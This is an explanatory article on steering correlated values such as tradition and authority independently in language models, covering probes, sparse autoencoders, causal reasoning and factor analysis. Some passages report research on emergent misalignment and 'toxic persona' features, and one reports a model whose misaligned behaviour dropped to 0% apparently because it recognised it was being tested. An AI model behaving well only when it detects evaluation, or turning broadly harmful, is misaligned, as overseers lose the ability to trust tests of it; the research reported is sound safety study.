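# Steering correlated values independently in a language model

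## Values, directions and steering in a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. In much of the early work, researchers steered single behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. They now also steer values, meaning how much importance a model gives to things like tradition, security or independence when it advises someone or judges a case.

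Suppose someone wants a model to give more weight to tradition. When a couple asks whether to keep their grandparents' wedding rites, the steered model should give more weight to the age of the custom, but it should not become more likely to tell them to obey the priest or the father. This is difficult because respect for tradition and respect for authority go together in most text, and a model trained on that text may have learned to link them. Can a person increase the first without changing the second, and does that require knowing why the two go together?

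*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a method that computes one steering vector per value and adds the vectors for the values that the user's profile calls for. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) steer models towards an organisation's code of conduct, which is drawn from a list of 21 workplace values. A single request can involve more than one of these values, such as Innovation and Confidentiality. In either setting, a vector that also shifts an unselected value gives the user something they did not ask for.

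A value dimension is a scale for placing a model's judgements or choices, such as how much weight the model gives to tradition. Two values covary when they rise and fall together across a stated set of cases. The set matters because values that covary across countries may not covary across prompts. The target value is the one a person means to change, and a cross-effect is any change the steering causes in another value.

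### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists, using information from other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model that Braun (2025) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token, so changing an activation in a middle layer can change the model's output.

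Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features a person would recognise correspond to directions in this space. Braun separates a weak version, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, on which all or nearly all of them are, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. Steering tradition needs only the weak version, and only for tradition. If f is a direction of length one, any activation splits into a part along f and a remainder perpendicular to it:

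h = (h·f) f + h⊥

The number h·f, called the projection, then serves as a measure of how much of the feature the activation contains.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a label off an activation. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that, say, the text favours tradition. A researcher fits w and b on activations from labelled texts and checks the accuracy on new ones. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, use probe accuracy as part of their criterion for choosing the layer at which to steer. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries carries the label. It does not mean that the model's later layers use that same sum. And if every text labelled "traditional" is also deferential, the probe may be picking up the deference.

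A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Its first half computes feature strengths z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its second half rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W₂z + b₂. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The researcher names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. Abootorabi and colleagues present sparse autoencoders as a way to deal with neurons that react to several unrelated concepts. Related concepts are harder to separate. If tradition and deference nearly always appear together in the training text, one feature for both can rebuild the activations almost as well as two, and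 more sparsely, so the autoencoder may not learn a feature for tradition alone.

### Value directions, addition and ablation

A value direction, v, is a vector in activation space along which researchers take a value to increase. The usual recipe collects activations from texts that express the value and from texts that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The direction found for a value depends a good deal on which responses go into the second group. Mittal and colleagues contrast responses that comply with a value with responses that do not, while Abootorabi and colleagues contrast answers that express the value with neutral ones. The direction from flouting tradition to honouring it may not match the direction from indifference to honouring it, though both would have the same name. Abootorabi and colleagues also define a value direction as the average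 shift that a steering method produces in the activations, which lets them compare methods that do not start from a vector.

Steering by addition pushes every activation the same distance along the direction:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. Mittal and colleagues make this change at one layer each time the model produces a token. If v is the plain difference of averages, α = 1 moves each activation by the average gap between the two groups of examples.

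Ablation removes whatever the activation already contains along the direction. With u as v rescaled to length one,

h' = h − (h·u) u

and the new projection, h'·u, is zero. How far an activation moves now depends on the activation: one with a large component along u changes a lot, and one with none does not change. Ablation is useful for asking what a model does without a given component. It has no dial, though, and so cannot set tradition at a chosen higher level. (Nor is zero necessarily neutral. If ordinary text has an average projection of 3, ablation leaves the model well below normal.) For the couple and their wedding rites, addition is the natural tool, and ablation might come in as a way to take out a component that belongs to authority.

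### Three maps of values and traits

Researchers must define authority before they can hold it constant, and the frameworks they borrow from psychology and political science define it differently.

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values by the goal each expresses and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One contrasts openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other contrasts self-enhancement (power, achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism, the remaining value, has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

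Tradition and conformity are so close that Schwartz (2022) puts them in a single wedge of the circle. Both involve subordinating oneself to expectations that society imposes, but they differ in what one submits to. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose demands may change, while tradition means deferring to customs and ideas handed down from the past. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into 19 narrower values. One of these, "conformity–rules", covers compliance with laws, rules and authority and is right next to tradition. Exercising authority over other people falls under power, in a different part of the circle. So "no more weight to authority" could mean no more weight to deferring to authority or no more weight to exercising it. Deference is harder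 to hold constant while steering tradition, because the two are adjacent on the circle.

Abootorabi and colleagues space 20 values 18 degrees apart on the circle and take the expected similarity of two values to be the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The even spacing is a simplification, since Schwartz and colleagues warn that distances around the circle may not be equal. Abootorabi and colleagues also use the circle to judge steering methods, holding that a good method should lift the neighbours of the value it targets and suppress the opposites. A method that scores well by this standard could be a poor one for someone who wants tradition without deference, because that requires a departure from the pattern.

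The second map, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places whole countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe traditional societies as stressing ties between parents and children, deference to authority, absolute moral standards and national pride, and as rejecting divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first and show less trust and less tolerance of outsiders, while those at the self-expression end have the opposite preferences.

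Each axis is based on five items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes. *Inglehart's values* lists their wording. For the traditional axis, respondents rate the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion and their national pride, and say whether greater respect for authority would be good. They also pick qualities that children should learn at home. Obedience and religious faith count toward one end of the axis, and independence and determination toward the other. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that factor analysis, a statistical method, reduces all ten items to two scores per person, and that the average scores of a country's respondents give its place on the map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds scenarios around the ten items to apply them to models.

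The traditional score on this map already includes respect for authority. If steering a model toward the traditional end of the axis increases its respect for authority, that result is partly due to how the score is built. Treating the two as separate values would mean removing the authority question from the score, and probably the obedience part of the child-rearing item too.

Inglehart and Welzel (2010) caution in *Changing Mass Priorities* that a relationship that holds between countries need not hold between individuals. Survey results at either level also don't directly measure the text that a model learns from. They make it plausible that tradition and authority go together in that text, but finding out how closely would require measuring it there.

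The third framework, the Big Five, describes personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A trait is a habitual way of thinking, feeling or acting, whereas a value is something a person holds to be important. None of the five traits corresponds to tradition or authority. The clearest link to Schwartz's circle is between openness and self-direction, and Schwartz and colleagues attribute it entirely to independence of thought, not independence of action. Researchers also steer models along these traits, and have the same worry that changing one will change another.

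### What independent steering means

Steering is independent when, over a stated range of strengths and prompts, it changes the target value by a chosen amount and changes the other value by less than a stated tolerance. Write T(α) for the weight that the model gives to tradition at strength α, and A(α) for the weight that it gives to authority, with α = 0 for the unsteered model. For every strength in the range, two conditions have to hold:

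T(α) − T(0) = δ(α), to within a stated margin

|A(α) − A(0)| < ε

Here δ(α) is the requested change at strength α, and ε is the tolerance. On a ten-point scale, a user might want tradition to rise by two points and accept any change in authority smaller than a quarter of a point. Without the first condition, a vector too weak to have any effect would pass.

Strong steering degrades the text, as Braun notes, which limits the range of usable strengths. If authority rises by one point on half of the prompts and falls by one point on the other half, the average change is zero even though authority changed on every prompt. A claim of independence should therefore say whether it covers each prompt or only the average. Finding a vector that raises tradition without changing authority also doesn't show whether another vector can raise authority without changing tradition.

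It is tempting to replace this definition with a geometric one. Researchers measure the overlap of two directions by their cosine,

cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Braun calls directions that are not perpendicular "entangled" and writes that only perpendicular ones allow independent change. If the amount of authority simply *is* the projection of h onto a unit authority direction w, that follows by arithmetic, since adding αv changes the projection by α(v·w). But the user cares about the model's judgements, and those come out of all the layers above the one where the steering took place. For a small α, the change in the authority that the model finally expresses is roughly

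α (g·v)

where g is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises expressed authority fastest. For independence, g·v has to be near zero. The direction w came from averaging examples, and nothing forces it to line up with g.

A two-dimensional example shows that the angle between two directions does not determine whether steering along one changes the other value. Let the tradition direction be (1, 0) and the authority direction (0, 1), which are perpendicular, and suppose the later layers compute expressed authority as 0.5x + y. Adding twice the tradition direction then raises expressed authority by 1. Now suppose instead that expressed authority depends only on y, but the deferential examples also happened to be traditional, so averaging produced (0.6, 0.8) as the authority direction. Its cosine with the tradition direction is 0.6, yet steering along (1, 0)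 does not change expressed authority. Real layers are nonlinear, so g also varies with the activation and with α, which is why the definition has to specify a range of strengths and a set of prompts.

If the two directions lie along the same line, no reweighting of them can produce a new direction, as Mittal and colleagues point out. A person would need different examples or a different method to get a vector that affects the two values differently.

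Two correlated values may still be independently steerable, because a correlation describes how they vary when nobody intervenes. Left and right shoe sizes correlate almost perfectly across people, but a cobbler can still lengthen one shoe. Similarly, tradition and authority could correlate strongly across texts while some vector shifts only tradition. Two scores could also be uncorrelated across prompts, yet both rise under a vector that makes the model agree with whatever statement it reads. A correlation is at most a clue to whether steering one value will also change the other. How good a clue it is depends on the source of the correlation, such as whether one value affects the other or something else affects both.

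## Why two values may move together, and what each reason predicts

If a model gives more weight to authority whenever it gives more weight to tradition, the two values may be linked in the people and texts behind the training data, in the training process, or in the computation the model performs on a prompt. Steering changes only the computation. A link in the data is a reason to suspect one in the computation, because the model learned from that data, but it doesn't show whether one exists or what form it takes.

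### Data, training and computation

*PERSONA* (2026), which covers steering by personality traits, attributes the overlap between trait vectors to the data. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions, probably because texts about anxious people often describe them as inattentive or clumsy too. Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't cover what the later layers do with the vectors.

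Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tested how well a human theory of values predicts changes in a model. They altered two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, either by giving them a role to play or by amplifying one sparse-autoencoder feature, and recorded which of 17 values shifted. They then compared the shifts with a graph of which value should affect which, drawn up by GPT-4o from Schwartz's theory. For both models and both methods, the values that should have changed according to the graph changed less often than the rest (51% against 60% in Gemma with role prompts), so relying on the graph to foresee side effects would have been worse than ignoring it. A graph that the researchers inferred from the models' own answers predicted the changes better: the values it marked changed in 57 to 74% of cases, and the others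 in 46 to 56%. The comparison is a little unfair to Schwartz, whose theory arranges values in a circle by compatibility but doesn't specify which value affects which, so GPT-4o had to supply the directions.

Training can change a link between values that came from the data. Abootorabi and colleagues compared how similar their best method's value vectors were to one another with how similar Schwartz's circle implies the values are. The rank correlation was 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. The choice of which layers to train also affects how strongly behaviours are linked. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to show a persona, such as an unsafe one, in one domain and measured how far it spread to others. When they trained only the later layers, the unsafe behaviour remained strong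 in the trained domain but spread less.

Within a single trained model, the cross-effects still depend on the vector. Abootorabi and colleagues compared methods that build a vector from differences between activations with methods that optimise it until the model prefers the desired answers. Both raised the target value by similar amounts. With the first group, steering tended to lift a value's neighbours on the circle and suppress its opposites, while with the optimised vectors the cross-effects bore almost no relation to the circle. (They did not disappear. They were just harder to predict.)

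### One correlation, three explanations

Let A and B be the weights a language model gives to tradition and authority on each of a large set of prompts, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose their correlation is 0.64. At least three simple statistical models produce exactly this correlation.

In the common-cause model, a third variable P influences both. P might be how conservative a speaker the model takes itself to be writing for, also with mean 0 and variance 1:

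A = 0.8P + e₁

B = 0.8P + e₂

The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent and have variance 0.36, which brings each total variance to 1. The correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In the direct-effect model, A influences B:

B = 0.64A + e₃

Here the noise has variance 1 − 0.64², or about 0.59.

In the overlapping-questions model, the values have nothing to do with each other and the fault is in the questionnaire. Suppose the authority questions ask whether a couple should follow an elder's wishes about a ritual. A model that favours tradition will say yes for the sake of the ritual. Writing R for its real regard for authority, which is independent of A and has variance 1, the authority score is

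B = 0.64A + 0.77R

Someone who only observes the language model can't tell these reasons apart. If all the variables follow normal distributions, then under each reason B averages 0.64 on prompts where A happens to equal 1.

The common-cause and direct-effect models differ in what happens to B when someone changes A. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(A = 1) for setting A to 1, as opposed to observing that A is 1. *Causality, mediation and time* describes the operation as surgery that removes the arrows pointing into A and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. In the common-cause model, do(A = 1) replaces the equation for A with A = 1. The equation for B is still 0.8P + e₂, which doesn't contain A, so the average of B stays at 0. In the direct-effect model, the equation for B does contain A, so the average of B becomes 0.64. Steering adds to a value instead of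 setting it to a fixed number, but the same reasoning applies.

| Source of the correlation | Average B when A happens to be 1 | Change in B after raising A by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.64 | 0 |
| A affects B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Only the questions overlap | 0.64 | 0.64 in the score, 0 in the regard for authority |

Authority (B) could instead affect tradition (A). Then raising A would leave B unchanged, but raising B by 1 would raise A by 0.64. Cross-effects can differ by direction even though a correlation is the same both ways. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) finds that Conformity dominates when it is combined as a target with Hedonism, an opposed value. That could be because one value affects the other, or just because the push toward one of them was stronger.

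### Steering the common cause, or something below it

Raising P by 1 raises both A and B by 0.8. This matters because nobody who steers a model gets to perform do(A = 1). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write steering as do(h := h + αv), an intervention on the activation. If the output then changes in the desired way, v is a usable handle on behaviour, but it may combine several concepts. Suppose a vector raises P by p, and also adds a to tradition and b to authority by routes that bypass P. Its effects are

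ΔA = 0.8p + a

ΔB = 0.8p + b

A vector that works entirely through P has to raise P by 1.25 to raise tradition by 1, which also raises authority by 1. This is more than the 0.64 one might guess from the correlation, because the noise terms weaken the correlation between the two values but not P's effect on either.

A vector with p = 0, a = 1 and b = 0 raises tradition alone. A common cause therefore does not prevent separate steering if the model computes something specific to tradition after P and before its answer. If both judgements came directly from one shared quantity, there would be no later quantity specific to tradition to steer.

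When A affects B directly, a second intervention can cancel the unwanted change in B. To raise tradition by 1 without changing authority, a person would steer toward tradition and also lower authority by 0.64. In the example this cancels the change exactly, because authority has no effect on tradition. A real authority vector will probably move tradition too. If it moves tradition by 0.5 for every unit of authority, then lowering authority by 0.64 also lowers tradition by 0.32, and both interventions have to be about one and a half times as strong to make up for it. If it moves tradition by 0.9 per unit, they have to be about 2.4 times as strong. If the two vectors move the values in the same ratio, cancelling the change in one value also cancels the change in the other. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that subtracting the vector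 of a second trait works well when the traits are opposed and has limited impact when they are closely aligned, which fits this arithmetic.

This offsetting also assumes that the effects of two interventions are additive. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested that assumption on concepts simpler than values: the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of synthetic sentences. In two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, they steered two sparse-autoencoder features separately, summed the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum accounted for at least 98% of the variance in every setting they tabulated. However, steering one feature often changed several concepts, so additive effects don't show that each feature controls only one concept. They measured the changes with a probe on the final layer, and the effects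 on long pieces of wedding advice may not add as closely.

### The assumed speaker as a common cause

The best-supported candidate for P is the persona, the character whose words the model is producing. A model that learns to predict novels, speeches and forum posts has to represent who is speaking, because that affects what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that later training refines one such character, the Assistant, which users meet in chat. On their account, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it, including in that person's other traits. If people who defend old wedding rites in the training text also tend to defer to priests, then training the model to defend the rites should make it more deferential.

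Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in single domains, such as car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers compared sparse-autoencoder features before and after this training and steered with the 1,000 that looked most promising. One of them, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Their explanation is that such a character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on that advice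 strengthens the character, including its other habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models, and brought misaligned models back close to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This connects a pattern in the training text to features that a person can steer.

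But the same feature did not control every kind of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona increased recommendations to break the law but did not increase factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce errors. In the notation above, there are several P's with different coefficients. Someone who wanted traditional but not deferential advice might look for a persona with that combination, such as a folk musician who loves old songs and distrusts the clergy. They might also look for a vector below the persona.

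Inoculation prompting is closer to a test of the common cause, because it keeps the behaviour but changes what it implies about the model's character. Training a model to write insecure code unasked can make it broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues describe experiments that trained on the same code but had the user request it, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Writing insecure code on request is ordinary obedience, so it is not evidence of a malicious character. If learning to write insecure code directly caused the other behaviours, changing the prompt should have made little difference. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) develops the related idea that how far a learned behaviour spreads depends on how the persona elicited by the training context compares with the model's default persona.

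The role prompts that Kang and colleagues used also look like interventions on a persona, since each gave the model a name, gender, job and personality type. In Gemma-2B-IT, a role prompt shifted 14.6 of the 17 values on average, while a single sparse-autoencoder feature shifted 4.3. A common cause would produce this difference, but so would role prompts being a stronger intervention than a single feature.

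The persona account should be treated with caution. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, instead of, or as well as, moving the Assistant toward a harmful one. It proposes repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to preserve its answers in the voices of other characters. If the Assistant still turned harmful, a shift of persona would be enough to explain it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. They also note that features which survive from the first stage of training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would bias the evidence toward their view. Finally, villains are stock characters whose vices writers have combined many thousands of times, and tradition and deference may be less closely associated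 than those vices.

### Does anyone need to know the cause?

Independent steering, as defined earlier, concerns only how much the two values change. One can check this without a theory of why they covary, by steering, measuring both values, and rejecting the vector if authority moves too far. In ecology, where experiments on whole populations are hard to run, *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* makes the general point that predicting the effect of an intervention requires either experimental evidence or a causal model. Experiments on a language model are easy to run, so why use a causal model as well?

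Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, make a broader case for this attitude. Their team at Google DeepMind gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now judges methods by their success at measurable tasks. Their leading example is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model detects tests. Nanda and colleagues had also expected classifiers built on interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that features that looked cleanly separated on correlational measures still had cross-effects when steered.

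Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would fit the same result but fail on later tests. They list cases where success didn't carry over: edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors that lose their calibration on unfamiliar inputs.

The common-cause model shows how this could happen to someone steering tradition. Consider two vectors. The *direct* vector adds 1 to tradition and touches nothing else. The *compensated* vector raises P by 1.25, which adds 1 to both values, and separately takes 1 off authority. A test of cross-effects can't distinguish them, because both raise tradition by 1 and leave authority where it was. Now change the conditions:

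| Condition | Direct vector (tradition, authority) | Compensated vector (tradition, authority) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | +1, 0 | +1, 0 |
| The prompt specifies the speaker, so P cannot move | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Double strength, if P can add at most 1 to authority | +2, 0 | +2, −1 |
| Retraining halves the effect of P on authority | +1, 0 | +1, −0.5 |

Someone who knew which vector they had could predict every row from the first, but otherwise they would have to rerun the test each time.

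Repeating the direct test is often the sensible choice. If the tested prompts are a random sample of those the model will meet, ordinary statistics justify extending the result to the rest, and repeating the test at a new steering strength or after retraining may take very little work. Current causal knowledge is also not very good. The graphs that Kang and colleagues inferred from the models' own answers did better than the one from human theory, yet about half of the values that should have stayed the same changed anyway. For a fixed model, a fixed strength and a familiar kind of prompt, the direct test is the better guide. The case for causal knowledge is much stronger when nobody can sample the prompts in advance, or when a developer has to choose among too many ways of retraining to try them all.

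Developers can sometimes use a regularity to make predictions without knowing its cause. Mukherjee and colleagues found that how often a model shows a persona in the trained domain predicts how often it does so elsewhere. The relationship follows roughly the same line across learning rates, training lengths and model families, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. But training different layers could change the line's slope, and a developer who knew only the line could not have predicted that.

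## Measuring two correlated values separately

If an authority score also depends on how much the model values tradition, it can't show whether steering tradition has changed how much the model values authority. For example, a couple might ask the model whether to keep their grandparents' wedding rites when their priest wants them to. Advice to keep the rites could reflect either value.

The remedy is to vary the two considerations independently, which experimenters call crossing them. A researcher writes four versions of the couple's question. The rites are either centuries old or a recent invention, and the priest either wants them or opposes them. The model then says, from 0 to 10, how strongly it recommends the rites. Its answers might look like this:

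| | Priest in favour | Priest against |
|---|---|---|
| Rites centuries old | 9 | 6 |
| Rites invented last year | 5 | 2 |

Making the rites old adds 4 points on average, and the priest's approval adds 3. Those two numbers are the weights the model gives to tradition and authority in this case. With only the top-left and bottom-right versions, the researcher would see scores of 9 and 2 and couldn't tell how much of the 7-point difference came from each value.

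Prompts on other topics, such as an inheritance or a village festival, give more pairs of weights. Crossing age and approval ensures that they are uncorrelated across the prompts, but their weights may still be correlated, because personas that care more about old customs may also care more about what the priest thinks. Factor analysis can then test whether the two sets of weights measure two values or one.

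### One factor or two

A factor model treats each answer as the sum of a constant, a contribution from something unobserved, and error:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

A question's intercept is the average answer when the factor is at zero, and its loading is how strongly the answer depends on the factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which questions load on which factor, estimates the loadings, and checks how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. Two models are obvious candidates for tradition and authority. In the two-factor model, the tradition questions load on one factor and the authority questions on another, and the factors may correlate. In the one-factor model, all the questions load on a single factor, which is equivalent to fixing that correlation at 1.

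Suppose tradition and authority are each measured with three questions, every question has variance 1 and a loading of 0.7, and the two factors correlate at 0.8. Two questions about the same value then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a tradition question and an authority question correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.39. With equal loadings, the one-factor model predicts the same correlation for every pair of questions. If those loadings are about 0.66, it predicts 0.43, which is 0.06 too low within a value and 0.04 too high across values. In a sample of 100, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.08, so either gap would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

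A likelihood-ratio test does better because it pools all fifteen correlations. If the answers are normally distributed, it rejects the one-factor model about 85% of the time with 100 cases, 57% with 50 and 32% with 25. The last figure is rough because the approximation is poor in small samples. With 50 cases, using six questions per value instead of three raises the rate from 57% to about 98%. Writing three more questions per value is usually easier than finding another fifty cases, particularly when the cases are language models.

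Simple totals would mislead in the other direction, making the two values look more distinct than they are. If the researcher adds up the three answers for each value, the totals correlate at 0.59 instead of the true 0.8, because error in the answers weakens the correlation.

Researchers also report fit indices, which summarise how far a model is from the data. The comparative fit index, or CFI, compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline in which no two questions correlate:

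CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² grows with the gap between predicted and observed correlations, and df is the number of correlations minus the number of quantities estimated from them. The subscript 0 marks the baseline. A perfect fit gives 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and researchers usually want it below 0.06 or 0.08.

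The wrong model can pass these thresholds. In the example, the data come from two factors, and the sample is so large that chance plays no part. The one-factor model still gets a CFI of 0.949, well above 0.90 and just short of 0.95. Its RMSEA of 0.10 is too high, so the indices disagree. It is better to fit both models and compare them than to check whether either passes a threshold.

### Discriminant validity

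Two scales have discriminant validity if they measure distinguishable things. One common check, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), divides the average correlation between questions about different values by the average correlation between questions about the same value. In the example this is 0.39/0.49, or 0.8, which matches the correlation between the factors. A common limit is 0.85, so tradition and authority would narrowly pass.

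Language models that answer as personas often fail this check. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in four workplace questionnaires as those people. The 263 employees in the full human sample exceeded the limit on 4 of 12 pairs of subscales. The models exceeded it on 67% of pairs on average, and only one model did as well as the humans. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two explanations, which they have not tested. A model may base every answer on one overall impression of a persona, such as "hardworking", or it may keep reusing a point on the scale that it chose early on. Both are more plausible when a model answers all 68 questions in one go, as it did here, so it is sensible to ask each question in a fresh conversation.

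Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, ran a discriminant check on activations instead of answers. They fitted probes for ten values, including discipline, integrity and curiosity, in six open-weight models, and applied every probe to texts about every value. The probes gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about the others. The ten probes therefore don't all detect the same thing, but the check is weak for two similar values, because a discipline probe that averages 5 on texts about discipline and 4 on texts about integrity would pass. The training texts also did not cross one value with another, so a discipline probe may partly detect integrity.

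Human data also fail such checks, including for the values in the wedding example. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, analysed answers to the 21 value questions in the European Social Survey from 20 countries. They could separate only seven of Schwartz's ten values. Tradition merged with conformity, benevolence with universalism, and power with achievement, and each pair is adjacent on the circle. But the survey has just two questions on tradition, and one of them asks about being humble and modest, which has little to do with old customs. In a published comment, Knoppen and Saris (2009) disputed the need to merge the values, and the later 19-value version of the theory made humility a value of its own. A failed test of discriminant validity can therefore mean that the values are inseparable or that the questions are bad. Bad questions are the easier explanation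 to test first, because the questions can be rewritten.

### What counts as a case

In a survey, each case is a person, but a researcher studying a language model has to choose what counts as a case. The meaning of a correlation between tradition and authority depends on that choice.

| Each case is a | A positive correlation means that |
|---|---|
| Prompt | situations that draw more traditional answers from the model also draw more deferential ones |
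| Persona | the model plays traditional people as deferential |
| Random seed | chance variation between runs moves both scores together |
| Model | models that favour tradition more than other models do also favour authority more |

Two values might correlate at 0.8 across models because some companies train for both and others for neither, even though a steering vector could shift either value alone inside any one model. For someone who wants to steer a particular model, correlations across prompts or personas are more relevant because they at least come from that model. Repeating runs with different seeds mainly helps estimate noise, since running 25 models thirty times each gives 750 rows of data but still only 25 models.

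For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models thirty times. He ran a factor analysis on the 240 questions in agree-or-disagree form, weighting the repeated runs so that each model counted as one case. The analysis produced five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Of the questions, 100 each loaded clearly on one factor.

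The factors replicated well. Contreras compared the first fifteen runs with the last fifteen and found that the similarity of the loadings was at least 0.957 for every factor, where 1 means identical. Confirmatory fit was much worse. With each of the 100 questions tied to a single factor, the CFI was 0.528. It rose to 0.646 when questions could load on several factors, and to 0.813 with single loadings and only the six strongest questions per factor, still below the usual threshold of 0.90. CFI tends to fall as the number of questions per factor grows, which partly explains the low values. The RMSEA of the 100-question model with single loadings was 0.079, which many researchers would accept, so here too the two indices lead to different conclusions about fit.

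High replication and poor fit are compatible because they test different claims. The two halves contain the same 25 models, so replication shows that these models answer consistently, but not that a new set of models would produce the same five factors. Contreras partly tested this by leaving out one developer at a time. Most factors remained, but verbosity's similarity dropped to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

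A clean set of factors may also describe only what models write about themselves. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a subset of them for the same five traits. Across the 25 models, self-descriptions and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average, and at −0.10 for deference. Models' scores on the agree-or-disagree questions were also nearly uncorrelated with their scores on multiple-choice scenarios written for the same traits (−0.07 on average). A questionnaire could thus separate a model's stated respect for tradition from its stated respect for authority without separating the weights it gives them when it advises a couple. Crossed cases avoid this problem because they measure the advice.

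### Similar factors by chance

Contreras measures similarity with Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, which is the cosine between two lists of loadings. Researchers usually call 0.85 fair similarity and 0.95 equivalence. But φ is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size, whatever their order. Suppose four questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one sample and the same loadings in reverse order in another. φ is still 0.94, even though the question that depends most on the factor in the first sample depends on it least in the second.

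Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested how similar each model's factors were to those of the human employees, and how much similarity would arise by chance. To estimate the chance level, they shuffled the question labels 500 times and recalculated φ, the measure of similarity. The results depended heavily on the questionnaire. On the work performance questionnaire, φ averaged 0.37 after shuffling, and all 30 models with a usable solution scored clearly above chance. On the work engagement questionnaire, φ averaged 0.76 after shuffling, and 10 of the 37 models scored within the range of chance. One of those ten had a φ of 0.856, which is high enough to count as fair similarity.

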